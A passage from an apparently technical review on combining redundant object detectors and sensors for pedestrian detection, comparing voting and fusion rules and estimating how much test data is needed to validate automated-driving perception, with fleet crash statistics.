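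That does not show which rule is best for a car, because false alarms with low confidence rank near the end and hardly affect mAP. A car that brakes for every box above a fixed confidence threshold would still brake for such a false alarm if its confidence were just above the threshold.

The paper recommends choosing a third detector that has a low Cer_OD with each of the existing two, not just a high Cov_OD with either. Its example starts from FCOS and SSD, the pair with the highest Cov_OD (0.929). Adding RT-DETR raises Cov_OD to 0.947, while adding YOLOv11n raises it to only 0.941. RT-DETR has a Cer_OD of 0.712 with FCOS and 0.675 with SSD, compared with 0.721 and 0.715 for YOLOv11n. The reasoning is that a detector that often disagrees with both members is less likely to share their common errors.

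But two detectors also disagree when one of them is bad. A program that never reported anything would have a Cer_OD of 0 with any partner in every image that contains an object, so it would rank first under the advice. It would even raise Cov_OD, because it would be right about all of its partner's false alarms.

In practice, an ensemble with high coverage can have a lower mAP than one of its members. FCOS alone has an mAP of 0.570. Adding SSD gives the pair with the best coverage but lowers the mAP to 0.551 under affirmative voting. Of the 35 trios, only the combination of YOLOv8n, RetinaNet and FCOS beat RetinaNet alone under affirmative voting, by 0.593 to 0.588, and none did under consensus voting. Coverage is useful for comparing detectors of similar quality, but a developer still has to check the ensemble's accuracy under the chosen voting rule.

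### Does coverage limit every voting rule?

Nagao and Machida state that the reliability of an ensemble M lies between the two measures under any voting strategy:

$$\mathrm{Cer\_OD}(M)\le \mathrm{Reliability}(M)\le \mathrm{Cov\_OD}(M)$$

Voting cannot correct an error that all members share, and it never discards a detection on which all members are right. This argument holds for affirmative, consensus and unanimous voting if reliability means the share of items in O(x) that the system handles correctly, averaged over the images.

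The experiments do not test the claim, because they report mAP instead of this reliability. Every reported mAP is below the corresponding Cer_OD. For the single detector, Cov_OD and Cer_OD are both 0.806, so its reliability must also be 0.806, but its mAP is 0.522.

The upper limit also fails for rules that create new boxes. *Weighted boxes fusion* (Solovyev, Wang and Gabruseva, 2019) averages the members' boxes instead of choosing one, and points out that the average can be accurate even when none of the members' boxes is. Suppose a pedestrian's labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high. Two detectors each place a box of the same size 30 pixels too low, one 4 pixels too far left and the other 4 too far right. Each box has an IoU of 0.46 with the label, so both detectors fail at the usual threshold of 0.5. The boxes have an IoU of 0.67 with each other, so the system merges them. The horizontal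 errors cancel out, and the merged box counts as a hit, with an IoU of 0.54.

This exception matters more for benchmark scores than for safety. Both detectors in the example detected a pedestrian in roughly the right place, and a car would probably have braked for either box. Averaging boxes cannot recover a pedestrian if no detector produced a box for them.

### The three rules on real images

Casado-García and Heras tested their rules and found that the best one depends on the errors the members make. On Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 object classes, they combined five detectors whose mAP ranged from 0.59 to 0.69. Affirmative voting raised mAP to 0.77, while consensus voting gave 0.68 and unanimous voting 0.51. On the person class alone, the best single detector scored 0.70, and the three rules scored 0.78, 0.70 and 0.53. They explain that these detectors raised few false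 alarms but often missed objects that another one found, which is when an any-member rule should work best.

Consensus voting performed best in a test where false alarms outnumbered misses. The task was to find stomata, the pores in plant leaves, in microscope images. A single detector processed nine altered versions of each image, such as flipped or rotated copies, and its outputs served as votes.

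| Rule | Pores found | Missed | False alarms | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 16,600 | 1,239 | 2,341 | 0.90 |
| Affirmative | 17,003 | 836 | 3,600 | 0.88 |
| Consensus | 16,509 | 1,330 | 1,551 | 0.92 |
| Unanimous | 12,272 | 5,567 | 589 | 0.80 |

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, weights misses and false alarms equally. Affirmative voting found 403 more pores than the original detector but raised 1,259 more false alarms, about three for each additional pore. That ratio is poor for a botanist, but many people would accept it for detecting pedestrians. Consensus voting removed 790 false alarms and lost only 91 pores.

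In a third test, three detectors searched images of document pages for tables. The best single detector had a weighted F1 score of 0.63. Affirmative voting reached 0.65, consensus voting 0.69 and unanimous voting 0.26. The test set had only 60 images, but the drop under unanimous voting is too large to be due to chance. One of the three detectors was much weaker than the others, and unanimous voting rejects any table that it misses, even if the other two find it.

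### Using confidence scores

The three voting rules give every box the same weight. A rule that uses confidence scores can accept a lone report if its score is high enough and reject it otherwise. The details of the rule matter a great deal. *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2021) showed this by comparing different ways to combine the outputs of two pedestrian detectors, one for a colour camera and one for a thermal camera.

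The simplest method keeps all boxes from both detectors. When both detect the same pedestrian, this produces two boxes, and the second counts as a false alarm. Keeping only the higher-scoring box of each overlapping pair removes the duplicates but still follows the any-member rule.

Averaging the two detectors' scores can rank a person found by both below a person found by only one. Suppose the colour detector gives one person a score of 0.80 and the thermal detector gives the same person 0.70, for an average of 0.75. A second person gets 0.85 from the colour detector and no score from the thermal one, so that person's score stays at 0.85.

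Chen and colleagues' own method, ProbEn, follows from Bayes' rule. If the two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent once we know the true class y, then

$$p(y\mid x_1,x_2)\propto\frac{p(y\mid x_1)\,p(y\mid x_2)}{p(y)}$$

With equal prior probabilities for "person" and "no person", the first person's combined score is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or 0.90. The second person's score stays at 0.85, because ProbEn treats the lack of a detection as missing information rather than as evidence that no person is there.

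The table gives log-average miss rates on KAIST, a set of paired colour and thermal street images. The last three rules keep the position of the higher-scoring box, so they differ only in how they combine scores.

| Method | Day | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera alone | 14.6% | 27.4% | 18.7% |
| Thermal camera alone | 24.6% | 7.8% | 19.0% |
| Keep all boxes | 37.9% | 22.6% | 32.7% |
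| Average the scores | 21.7% | 15.2% | 19.5% |
| Keep the higher score | 13.3% | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| ProbEn | 10.2% | 5.5% | 8.6% |

The same two detectors therefore miss between 8.6 and 32.7 percent, depending only on the rule that combines their outputs. Averaging box positions as well lowers ProbEn's miss rate slightly, to 8.5 percent. A single network that merged the two images partway through missed 14.5 percent, more than late fusion with ProbEn did here.

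This is good evidence for acting on one detector's report. The rule that keeps the higher score misses far fewer people than either camera does alone, and the log-average miss rate compares methods at the same numbers of false alarms, so the improvement doesn't come from allowing more of them. But the cameras have unusually complementary weaknesses, and the test leaves out pedestrians who are partly hidden or less than 55 pixels tall.

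The prior in Bayes' rule can also help detect pedestrians when neither detector is confident. Suppose both detectors give a score of 0.4 at a place where the prior probability of a person is 0.1. The combined probability is then 0.8, because both scores are well above the prior. At a threshold of 0.5, both detectors would have missed the person, so a combined answer can again beat $A_1$. Chen and colleagues assume equal priors by default, which would give a combined probability of 0.31 for the same scores.

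When a colour camera detects nobody at night, it is reasonable to treat the result as missing information. This is less reasonable in daylight, when a good camera's failure to detect anybody is evidence that nobody is there. Weighted boxes fusion always counts a missing detection as evidence against a pedestrian. It averages the scores of overlapping boxes and multiplies the result by the fraction of models that contributed, so a pedestrian whom only one of five detectors reports, with a confidence of 0.9, gets a score of 0.18. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, two EfficientDet networks with mAP scores of 0.513 and 0.521 reached 0.534 with fusion and 0.527 when the highest-scoring box was kept instead. (These scores are stricter than those above, since they average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.) The discount suits similar detectors that process the same image,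 but it would suppress most of what only a thermal camera can detect at night.

A detector can also estimate the uncertainty in a box's position. Roza (2020) reports in *Assessing Box Merging Strategies and Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Multimodel Object Detection* that this estimate predicts detection quality better than the confidence score does, but that using it to merge boxes brought no significant improvement.

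### Giving safer members more weight

Developers can also weight members by their past record. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) rated every confusion between traffic signs by severity. For example, reading a limit of 30 km/h as 80 is severe, while confusing a pedestrian crossing with a school crossing is harmless. They multiplied the severity of each confusion by its frequency to get a risk score for each of three networks, and gave each network a weight inversely proportional to its risk. The weights were 0.573 for EfficientNetB0, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.126 for AlexNet.

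| Method | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Sum of probabilities | 98.32% | 14 | 47 |
| Weighted sum of probabilities | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

The majority vote was less accurate than the best network, partly because the researchers used AlexNet's answer whenever all three networks disagreed, and AlexNet was the weakest. Adding up the networks' probabilities did better, and weighting them reduced severe errors further. The gains were small in absolute terms. On the 6,315 test images, the weighted sum got about 17 more signs right than EfficientNetB0 and made six fewer severe errors.

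Gao and colleagues also applied the same weights to the networks' votes instead of their probabilities. EfficientNetB0's weight exceeds the other two combined, so the weighted vote always matches EfficientNetB0's own prediction. The printed accuracy of 97.13 percent is therefore probably a misprint for 98.13. When the weights are applied to probabilities, the other two networks can still change the result if EfficientNetB0's prediction has low confidence.

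Weights based on past performance cannot show which network is right on a particular image. If network 5 in the table of ten images got a low weight for its poor overall record, the system would ignore it on image 5, the one image where it alone was right.

### Correct boxes coincide

Correct detections of a pedestrian tend to put the box in the same place, while false alarms can appear almost anywhere, so a correct minority can win the vote. Hajdu and colleagues developed their general formula for such votes, given in an earlier section, to find the optic disc, a bright round patch in images of the retina. Each algorithm votes for one pixel as the centre of the disc. The system then looks for the circle the size of an optic disc that contains the most votes.

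In tests with simulated independent voters, each correct 60 percent of the time, the spatial vote did no better than an ordinary majority vote when there were three voters, at about 64 percent. With nine voters, the spatial vote was right 99 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a majority vote.

Real algorithms make correlated errors, so the gain was smaller. On 1,200 retinal images, six algorithms with individual accuracies between 31.5 and 97.7 percent reached 98.1 percent together. When the researchers required more than half of the votes to fall within the circle, the best ensemble they could find reached only 94.4 percent, less than the best single algorithm. Including the weakest algorithm did not lower the six-algorithm ensemble's accuracy, presumably because its wrong votes seldom coincided with those of the other algorithms. Without it, accuracy fell to 97.9 percent.

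Every retinal image contains exactly one optic disc, so the system can always choose the place with the most votes. The number of pedestrians in a street varies and may be zero, so a car needs a minimum number of votes to report one. Scattered errors still help, because they allow a lower minimum. Suppose each of five detectors raises one false alarm per image, equally likely to be in any of 100 separate places. The any-member rule would output about five false alarms per image, but a rule that requires two overlapping boxes would output only about one in every ten images. If each detector independently finds 40 percent of heavily hidden pedestrians, the any-member rule finds 92 percent of them, the two-box rule 66 percent, and a majority vote 32 percent.

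The calculation assumes that nothing in the scene makes false alarms more likely at a particular spot. But a statue or a poster of a person may fool several detectors at once, and their false boxes will coincide just as correct ones do. How well this kind of voting works in traffic therefore depends on how strongly the detectors' false alarms are correlated, which developers have to measure separately from the correlation between their misses.

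### Repeated answers from language models

Language models have the same problem when they answer a question several times. The probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right is called *pass@k*, and *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) uses the difference between pass@k and the accuracy of a vote to measure how many correct answers the vote fails to return. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 answers from a small, older Llama model to each of 500 mathematics problems. At least one answer was right for 88 percent of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45 percent. More samples keep raising the first figure, while the vote settles more firmly on the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is right. Scattered errors help here too. The right answer had an outright majority on only 20 percent of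 the problems, and it won the vote on others because the wrong answers were split. A newer model does not necessarily choose better. In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026), Gemini Flash predicted a particular person's stance on a topic. When it generated varied candidates, the correct stance was among them in 73.2 percent of cases, but it selected that stance in only 34.8 percent of those, or about 25 percent of all cases. A method based on agreement selected the correct stance 81 percent of the time when it was among the candidates, but it was among them in only 33.8 percent of cases, so overall accuracy was about 27 percent.

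### A proposer and its verifiers

Both results suggest separating the two jobs, with one component generating many candidates and others judging them. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) measures how well a selection rule R does the second job by the share of the available improvement over a majority vote that it achieves:

$$\eta_R=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}(R)-\mathrm{Acc}(\mathrm{Maj})}{\mathrm{pass@}K-\mathrm{Acc}(\mathrm{Maj})}$$

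By this measure, the selector trained for the five perceptrons in the first section achieved 92 percent of the possible improvement. That was an artificial problem with two classes, and detecting pedestrians is harder.

Du, El-Khamy and colleagues (2016), in *Fused DNN*, applied the idea to pedestrian detection. Their first network, the proposer, outputs every box with a confidence above 0.01. It finds nearly all pedestrians this way, along with a great many false alarms. Two classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, then examine each proposed box and estimate the probability p that it contains a pedestrian. Each classifier multiplies the box's original score by

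$$\max\left(\frac{p}{0.7},\;0.1\right)$$

A verifier's probability above 0.7 raises the score, and a lower one reduces it, but never to less than a tenth of its previous value. Suppose the proposer gives a box a score of 0.5, and the two verifiers give it probabilities of 0.95 and 0.35. The score is multiplied by 1.36 and by 0.5, which gives 0.34, so the second verifier weakens the detection without eliminating it.

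The researchers compared this with hard rejection, in which a single verifier can remove a box by giving it a probability below 0.5. The table shows log-average miss rates on the Caltech pedestrian dataset, for people who are at least 50 pixels tall and either fully visible or partly hidden.

| System | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Proposer alone | 13.06% |
| With GoogLeNet | 9.41% |
| With ResNet-50 | 8.97% |
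| With both verifiers | 8.65% |
| With both verifiers, hard rejection | 20.67% |
| With a perfect verifier | 4% |

The two verifiers achieved about half the improvement that a perfect verifier would bring. Hard rejection was worse than using no verifier, because it discards a correct detection whenever either verifier wrongly rejects it. Unanimous voting failed in the search for tables for the same reason. The second verifier added little to the first, which suggests that many boxes were difficult for both.

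A network that is good at producing correct answers may not be good at recognising them, as a verifier must. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) cites evidence that models which answer questions about images do worse when they check their own answers than when they take a majority vote. Du and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training their verifiers on the proposer's output, including its false alarms.

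The arrangement also saves computation, since the verifiers run only on the proposed boxes instead of the whole image. On a graphics card of the time, the complete system took 0.3 seconds per image, or 0.16 seconds if it skipped boxes less than 40 pixels tall. Skipping small boxes is risky because distant pedestrians appear small, and a fast car has to start braking while they are still far away.

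Even a perfect verifier would leave a miss rate of 4 percent, because it can only check boxes that the proposer has produced. Running several proposers and passing all their boxes to the verifiers would reduce that rate if the proposers missed different people. The system would then act on a box from any one proposer unless the verifiers strongly rejected it.

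## How much test data it takes to establish the figure

A developer who relies on an ensemble has to know how often all its members fail together. This happens rarely in a good ensemble, and the rarer it is, the more test data the developer needs to measure the rate.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. It then gets through N trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^N$. A developer who has seen no failures can reject every failure rate for which this probability is below some small number α. Solving for N gives

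$$N\ge\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{-\ln\alpha}{p}$$

After enough trials without a failure, the developer can state with confidence 1 − α that the failure rate is below p. This takes about 3/p trials at 95 percent confidence and about 9.2/p at 99.99 percent. For an ensemble, a trial is an image and a failure is an image on which every member is wrong, so the rule gives a lower limit for $A_1$. If a test of 10,000 images produces no joint failure, $A_1$ is at least 99.97 percent at 95 percent confidence. Raising that limit to 99.9999 percent takes about three million images, again without a joint failure.

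A system that is only slightly better than the target will probably fail such a test. If its true failure rate is half of p, it has a 22 percent chance of completing 3/p trials without a failure, and if its rate is a tenth of p, the chance is 74 percent. The developer can allow one failure by planning 4.7/p trials, or two by planning 6.3/p, but has to choose before the test starts, because extending a test in response to a failure biases the result.

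A system that passes at 95 percent confidence may also have less than a 95 percent chance of meeting the target. Berk and colleagues give an example in which only 20 percent of the systems tested are good enough, and half of the good ones pass. Of 100 systems, 10 good ones pass, along with 4 (5 percent) of the 80 bad ones, so 4 of the 14 approved systems, almost 30 percent, miss the target.

### Five joint failures in 10,000 images

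Most test sets contain a few joint failures. Suppose five networks all miss the pedestrian in 5 of 10,000 test images. The measured $A_1$ is 99.95 percent, and the exact 95 percent confidence interval (Clopper-Pearson, calculated from the binomial distribution) runs from 99.88 to 99.98 percent. Although these limits are close, the joint miss rates they imply differ by a factor of about seven, from one pedestrian in 6,200 to one in 860. If a second ensemble had 10 joint failures on another 10,000 images, the developer could not conclude that the first was better, because two equally good ensembles would differ by at least this much about 30 percent of the time.

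Gottschalk and colleagues tested on 2,000 three-dimensional digits, so a joint failure rate of 3 percent means about 60 digits. A single run with 60 joint failures gives an interval from 2.3 to 3.8 percent.

The calculation treats the images as independent, but test images often come from video. Suppose the 10,000 images show 500 pedestrians, 20 images each, and all five failures are on images of the same person. The ensemble then failed on 1 of 500 pedestrians, and the interval for the failure rate per pedestrian runs from 0.005 to 1.1 percent.

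Wrong labels matter more as failures become rarer. If one label in a thousand is wrong, ten of the 10,000 images are mislabeled, and five networks that classified them correctly would appear to fail together on all ten. That is twice as many as the five failures being studied, so a developer has to check every apparent joint failure by hand. That check doesn't find pedestrians whom both the networks and the annotators overlooked.

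### From road deaths to 1.5 trillion frames

Road deaths are so rare that the zero-failure rule requires very large tests. Gottschalk and colleagues start from the German statistics for 2019, which record 3,046 deaths, or one per 250 million kilometres. From this rate, they calculate how many labelled camera frames it would take to show that a car's perception is safe enough.

| Step | Most favourable case | Least favourable case |
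|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| One labelled frame every | 10 m | 1 m |
| Frames per fatal accident | 25 billion | 2.5 trillion |
| Multiplied for statistical confidence | by 3.0, to 75 billion | by 9.2, to 23 trillion |
| Multiplied because people expect more of machines | by 10, to 750 billion | by 100, to 2,300 trillion |
| Multiplied because perception may use only part of the accepted risk | by 2, to 1.5 trillion | by 10, to 23,000 trillion |

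Only the figure of 250 million kilometres comes from traffic statistics, and even that is a simplification, because it ignores that some accidents kill several people and that many of the dead did not cause the accident. The researchers multiply it by ten in the least favourable case to allow for this. They describe four of their inputs as *ad hoc* assumptions: that factor, the spacing of the frames, the extra safety and perception's share of the risk. They ask for public debate on several of these. The favourable case also assumes that the test produces no failures.

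The researchers space the frames out instead of using the camera's real rate of 20 to 30 frames per second, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. They keep frames that look harmless, because some fatal crashes involving driver-assistance systems began in situations that a person would not have considered dangerous.

Labelling a frame takes 5 to 90 minutes of human work, so labelling the whole test set would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros in the favourable case. That is about a third of Germany's annual economic output of 3.5 trillion. Automatic labelling could reduce the cost, but its errors would have to be rarer than the failures the test is meant to find. Testing for injuries instead of deaths would cut the number of frames needed by a factor of about 127, to roughly 12 billion.

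Kalra and Paddock had reached a similar conclusion in 2016, in *Driving to safety*. Gottschalk and colleagues summarise its estimate as hundreds of millions to billions of test kilometres. If the car only has to match the average German driver, with no extra safety factors, the zero-failure rule requires 750 million kilometres without a death, which is within this range. A hundred cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would need 17 years to cover that distance.

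### What two independent networks would save

Redundancy could reduce the amount of test data needed. Under the any-member rule, the car misses a pedestrian only when both of its networks do. If the networks fail independently, the joint failure rate stays below $p$ as long as each network's failure rate is below $\sqrt{p}$.

In the favourable case, the accepted rate is a twentieth of the human one, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per kilometre. Its square root is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, so each network may fail once in 71,000 kilometres instead of once in five billion. To have 95 percent confidence in the results for both networks together, the developer needs 97.5 percent confidence in each, which raises the factor from 3.0 to 3.7. Each network needs 261,000 kilometres of test data. With 100 frames per kilometre and separate data for each network, the total is 52 million frames, about 29,000 times fewer than 1.5 trillion.

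For three independent networks, the same formula gives 2.1 million frames. (The preprint prints 1.54 million, because it leaves out the correction for testing three networks at once.)

These totals depend on what counts as failing together. Gottschalk and colleagues treat each kilometre as one trial, so two networks fail together if both fail anywhere in the same kilometre. If each frame were a trial, they would have to fail on the same frame, and the total for two networks would fall to 5.2 million, even though the networks and the road would be the same. Because the square-root rule gives a lower total when trials are shorter, a developer has to justify the length of a trial by how long a failure must last to cause a crash.

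The saving also applies only to misses, since testing the networks separately does not make the any-member rule's false alarms any rarer.

### What a small correlation costs

By the earlier formula for two members, networks with error correlation ρ and a small failure rate p fail together at a rate of about

$$\rho\,p+p^2$$

At p = 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ and ρ = 0.01, the first term is about 700 times larger than the second. The joint failure rate is therefore roughly a hundredth of the single-network rate, so redundancy relaxes each network's requirement by a factor of only 100. With two test sets and the stricter confidence level, testing still requires 37 billion frames. The table shows the same calculation for other correlations.

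| Error correlation | Failures allowed per network | Frames for both networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one in 71,000 km | 52 million |
| 0.00001 | one in 100,000 km | 74 million |
| 0.001 | one in 5 million km | 3.7 billion |
| 0.01 | one in 50 million km | 37 billion |
| 0.24 | one in 1.2 billion km | 890 billion |
| 0.67 | one in 3.4 billion km | 2.5 trillion |

The last two rows use the correlations measured for the digit and letter networks. Those networks made ordinary mistakes on small images, and the correlation between rare, deadly failures could be higher or lower. But if it were near 0.67, testing the networks separately would take more data than the 1.5 trillion frames needed to test the pair as a single system. The two methods would need the same amount of data at a correlation of about 0.41.

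A third network helps less than one might hope. Gottschalk and colleagues assume a correlation of 0.01 between the first two networks, and again between their joint failures and those of the third. The requirement for each network then becomes 1,000 times easier to meet, which leaves about 6 billion frames. (The preprint gives 5.04 billion, apparently because it swaps the correction factors for its best and worst cases.)

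### Proving that the correlation is small

To get nearly the full benefit of redundancy, the developer has to show that ρ is no larger than about $\sqrt{p}$, where p is again the accepted failure rate of the whole system. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate how much data this takes if the true correlation is exactly zero. With N observations, the uncertainty of a measured correlation near zero is about $z/\sqrt{N}$, where z depends on the confidence level. Setting this equal to $\sqrt{p}$ gives

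$$N\approx\frac{z^2}{p}$$

This has the same form as the zero-failure rule. At 95 percent confidence, the preprint uses a z² of 2.7, which gives 13.5 billion kilometres, compared with 15 billion for testing the whole system directly. (The value 2.7 belongs to a one-sided limit. The two-sided interval that the preprint describes would need 3.8, and therefore 19 billion kilometres.)

The formula relies on a normal approximation that is doubtful for such rare events, but there is a simpler reason to expect the same result. Two independent networks that each fail once in 71,000 kilometres would fail together once in five billion kilometres. A correlation of 0.000014 would double that rate. To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to drive far enough to observe joint failures, which redundancy was supposed to make unnecessary.

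A developer can still use the design to argue for independence, for example by pointing out that radar does not need light. Gottschalk and colleagues accept such indirect arguments if someone checks the assumptions behind them. The small amount of test data then supports the safety claim only together with the design argument.

### Test drives for three sensors

Berk and colleagues did a similar calculation, in hours of driving, for sensors such as lidar and radar. Their hypothetical target is at most one safety-relevant error (a miss, a false alarm or a badly wrong position) in ten million hours. A single sensor would need 19.2 million hours of test driving without an error, which is about 2,200 years of continuous driving for one car. The zero-failure rule would require 30 million hours. Their Bayesian method gives a lower figure because its prior favours low error rates more than a uniform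 prior would.

They then combine three identical sensors by majority vote and ask how long each sensor must be tested for the vote to meet the target. The table gives their results for correlations of 0, 0.0001 and 1. The other two rows follow from the beta-binomial model.

| Error correlation | Test hours per sensor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 |
| 0.01 | 570,000 |
| 0.5 | 16 million |
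| 1 | 19.2 million |

The figure of 40 hours comes from a model in which two sensors fail together only if they err in the same measurement cycle, which lasts a twentieth of a second. If errors within the same second counted as joint failures, the figure would be about 175 hours.

Berk and colleagues also require the test to contain each kind of weather in its usual proportion. In their example, snow falls 5 percent of the time, so a 19.2-million-hour test includes 960,000 hours of snow, and a 40-hour test would include two. The short test is valid only if the sensors don't tend to fail together in snow, and two hours are unlikely to reveal it if they do. Berk and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is then to show that the sensors' failures have a low correlation, which probably takes more testing than the sensors themselves do.

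A later paper, *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), applies the method to a target of one error in a billion hours, which aviation uses for catastrophic accidents. Testing the whole system would take about two billion hours, but with three independent sensors and a two-out-of-three vote, it would take around a thousand hours per sensor. Berk and colleagues expect sensors that use different physical principles to be only weakly dependent, but say this dependence still has to be measured. They also point out that a camera may contribute little at night, so a car with three sensors may have only two for part of the time.

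### Estimating reliability without labels

Labels are a large part of the cost, so some of the same researchers have tried to do without them. If two sensors report an object and a third does not, the third has probably missed it. From many such disagreements, a statistical model can estimate how often each sensor is wrong without a record of what was really there.

With three sensors, each scene produces one of eight patterns of reports, from none to all three. The model treats the true state of the scene as unknown, and fitting it means finding the miss rates, false-alarm rates and frequency of objects that best account for how often each pattern occurs. Berk and colleagues explain that this gives the correct rates if the model adequately describes the dependence between the sensors.

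Three sensors are too few to test whether their errors are independent. The frequencies of the eight possible output patterns add up to one, so they provide only seven independent numbers. A model with independent errors has seven unknowns: three miss rates, three false-alarm rates and the frequency of objects. Fitting the model uses all seven numbers and leaves none to test the assumption of independence.

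Suppose 10 percent of pedestrians are invisible to all three sensors, each sensor independently misses 10 percent of the rest, and there are no false alarms. Each sensor then misses 19 percent of pedestrians, and all three miss 10.1 percent. But when all three miss a pedestrian, their data look the same as for an empty street. A model that assumes the sensors' misses are independent would fit the data perfectly by estimating slightly fewer pedestrians, a miss rate of 10 percent per sensor and a joint miss rate of 0.1 percent, which is too low by a factor of 100.

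Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, tried the approach on a public dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo. They converted each sensor's list of objects into a yes/no record of whether an area was occupied. Some of their estimates came close to the true reliabilities, but the results changed with the method's settings. Disagreements between sensors are useful for finding individual errors in fleet data, but they cannot establish $A_1$, because a joint miss produces no disagreement.

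### Testing one condition at a time

BMW used a more elaborate version of this reasoning to get approval for its first *Level 3* system, which drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with an invented example. Three sensors trigger braking when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. The paper adds one to each count and divides by 1,002, a standard Bayesian estimate that avoids a miss rate of exactly zero. If the sensors are independent, the vote then misses about one pedestrian in 91,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss.

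The result is an average estimate with no safety margin. With a correlation of 0.01 between the sensors, the vote would miss about six times as many pedestrians. The 1,000 encounters contain only three misses in total, too few to reveal such a correlation.

Werling and colleagues therefore look for conditions that affect several parts of the system at once, such as rain, which shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also makes the road slippery. They keep even a weak influence in the model if it acts on several redundant channels. Engineers then create the rare conditions on a test track, measure performance in each, and use a simulation to combine the results according to how often each condition occurs on the road.

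Testing in the shared conditions that make detectors fail together can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. In the earlier example of a camera, a lidar and a radar detector, each missed one pedestrian in five in heavy snow, and all three missed the same pedestrian in one encounter in 12,500 overall. A thousand encounters in ordinary traffic would probably include no joint miss, while a thousand in heavy snow would include about eight. But the method works only for conditions that engineers have thought of and can reproduce. Joint failures with an unknown cause would still appear only in a very large road test.

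### What the safety standards require

Three international standards cover this area, and none of them sets a limit for the correlation between redundant networks.

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers faults in hardware and software. It lets developers divide a strict safety requirement between redundant elements, each built to a less demanding level, if the elements are sufficiently independent. Developers support the claim of independence by looking for common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply, and don't have to measure an error correlation. Werling and colleagues argue that the standard fits perception badly, because developers following it are expected to correct every error they find. A pedestrian detector will always miss somebody under some conditions, even when its hardware and software work as designed.

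ISO 21448 (2022) covers that kind of failure. For cars at Level 3 and above, it suggests translating an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for its components. Redundancy and correlation matter at this step, but Werling and colleagues find the standard vague about how to do it. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts both standards to machine learning but assumes that developers already have the component targets. As of March 2025, Werling and colleagues considered the existing standards insufficient on their own to validate a car at Level 3 or above.

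A car supervised by a human driver needs less testing. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system with limited steering force, where one failure in 1,000 hours might be acceptable because the driver can easily correct it. The zero-failure rule then requires 3,000 hours without a failure, which a small test fleet can drive in a few months.

### What driverless fleets have shown

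Driverless taxis now provide direct evidence on a scale that seemed remote when Gottschalk and colleagues did their calculation, and crashes can be counted without labelling frames. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver in five US urban areas through June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for where its cars drive. The cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had. Crashes with any reported injury were 82 percent less frequent.

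Crashes that injured a pedestrian are the most relevant to pedestrian detection. Waymo had 7, compared with an expected 93. If the expected number is exact, the 95 percent interval for the reduction is 84 to 97 percent.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) analysed a smaller part of the record, about 50 million driverless miles, in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It found 64 crashes serious enough for a police report, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. The rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than for humans, but the sample there was small.

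Some of the difference in injuries comes from empty cars. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from all operators and found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the more serious driverless crashes and in 66 percent of comparable crashes of human-driven cars. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the driverless share rose to 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. Empty cars hardly affect the pedestrian figures, because the injured person is outside the car.

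Jang also compared how often driverless cars and human drivers run into the vehicle ahead. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times for every time they struck another vehicle, while the ratio for human drivers is one to one. This suggests that driverless cars rarely fail to notice a vehicle in front of them or brake too late, though most of the crashes in the sample involved one operator, Waymo.

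The fleet data set an upper limit on the rate of harmful perception failures. Even if poor perception had caused all seven pedestrian injury crashes, the rate would be one per 39 million miles, and with 95 percent confidence no more than one per 21 million. This limit applies to Waymo's operating conditions, which for this comparison exclude freeways and include little or no snow.

Crash counts provide little information about how well the networks inside the car perform. Crash reports don't record a miss that a later frame, another sensor or an alert pedestrian made up for, or a correct detection that the system discarded. A fleet could have few crashes because its networks seldom fail together, or because its cars drive cautiously enough that many joint failures don't cause a crash. Crash counts therefore give neither $A_1$ nor the error correlation.

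Deaths are still too rare for a direct test. At the German average of 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres, human drivers would have caused between one and two deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, but the zero-failure rule requires at least three expected deaths. Waymo has driven about 3 percent of the 15 billion kilometres needed to test the stricter target in Gottschalk and colleagues' favourable case.

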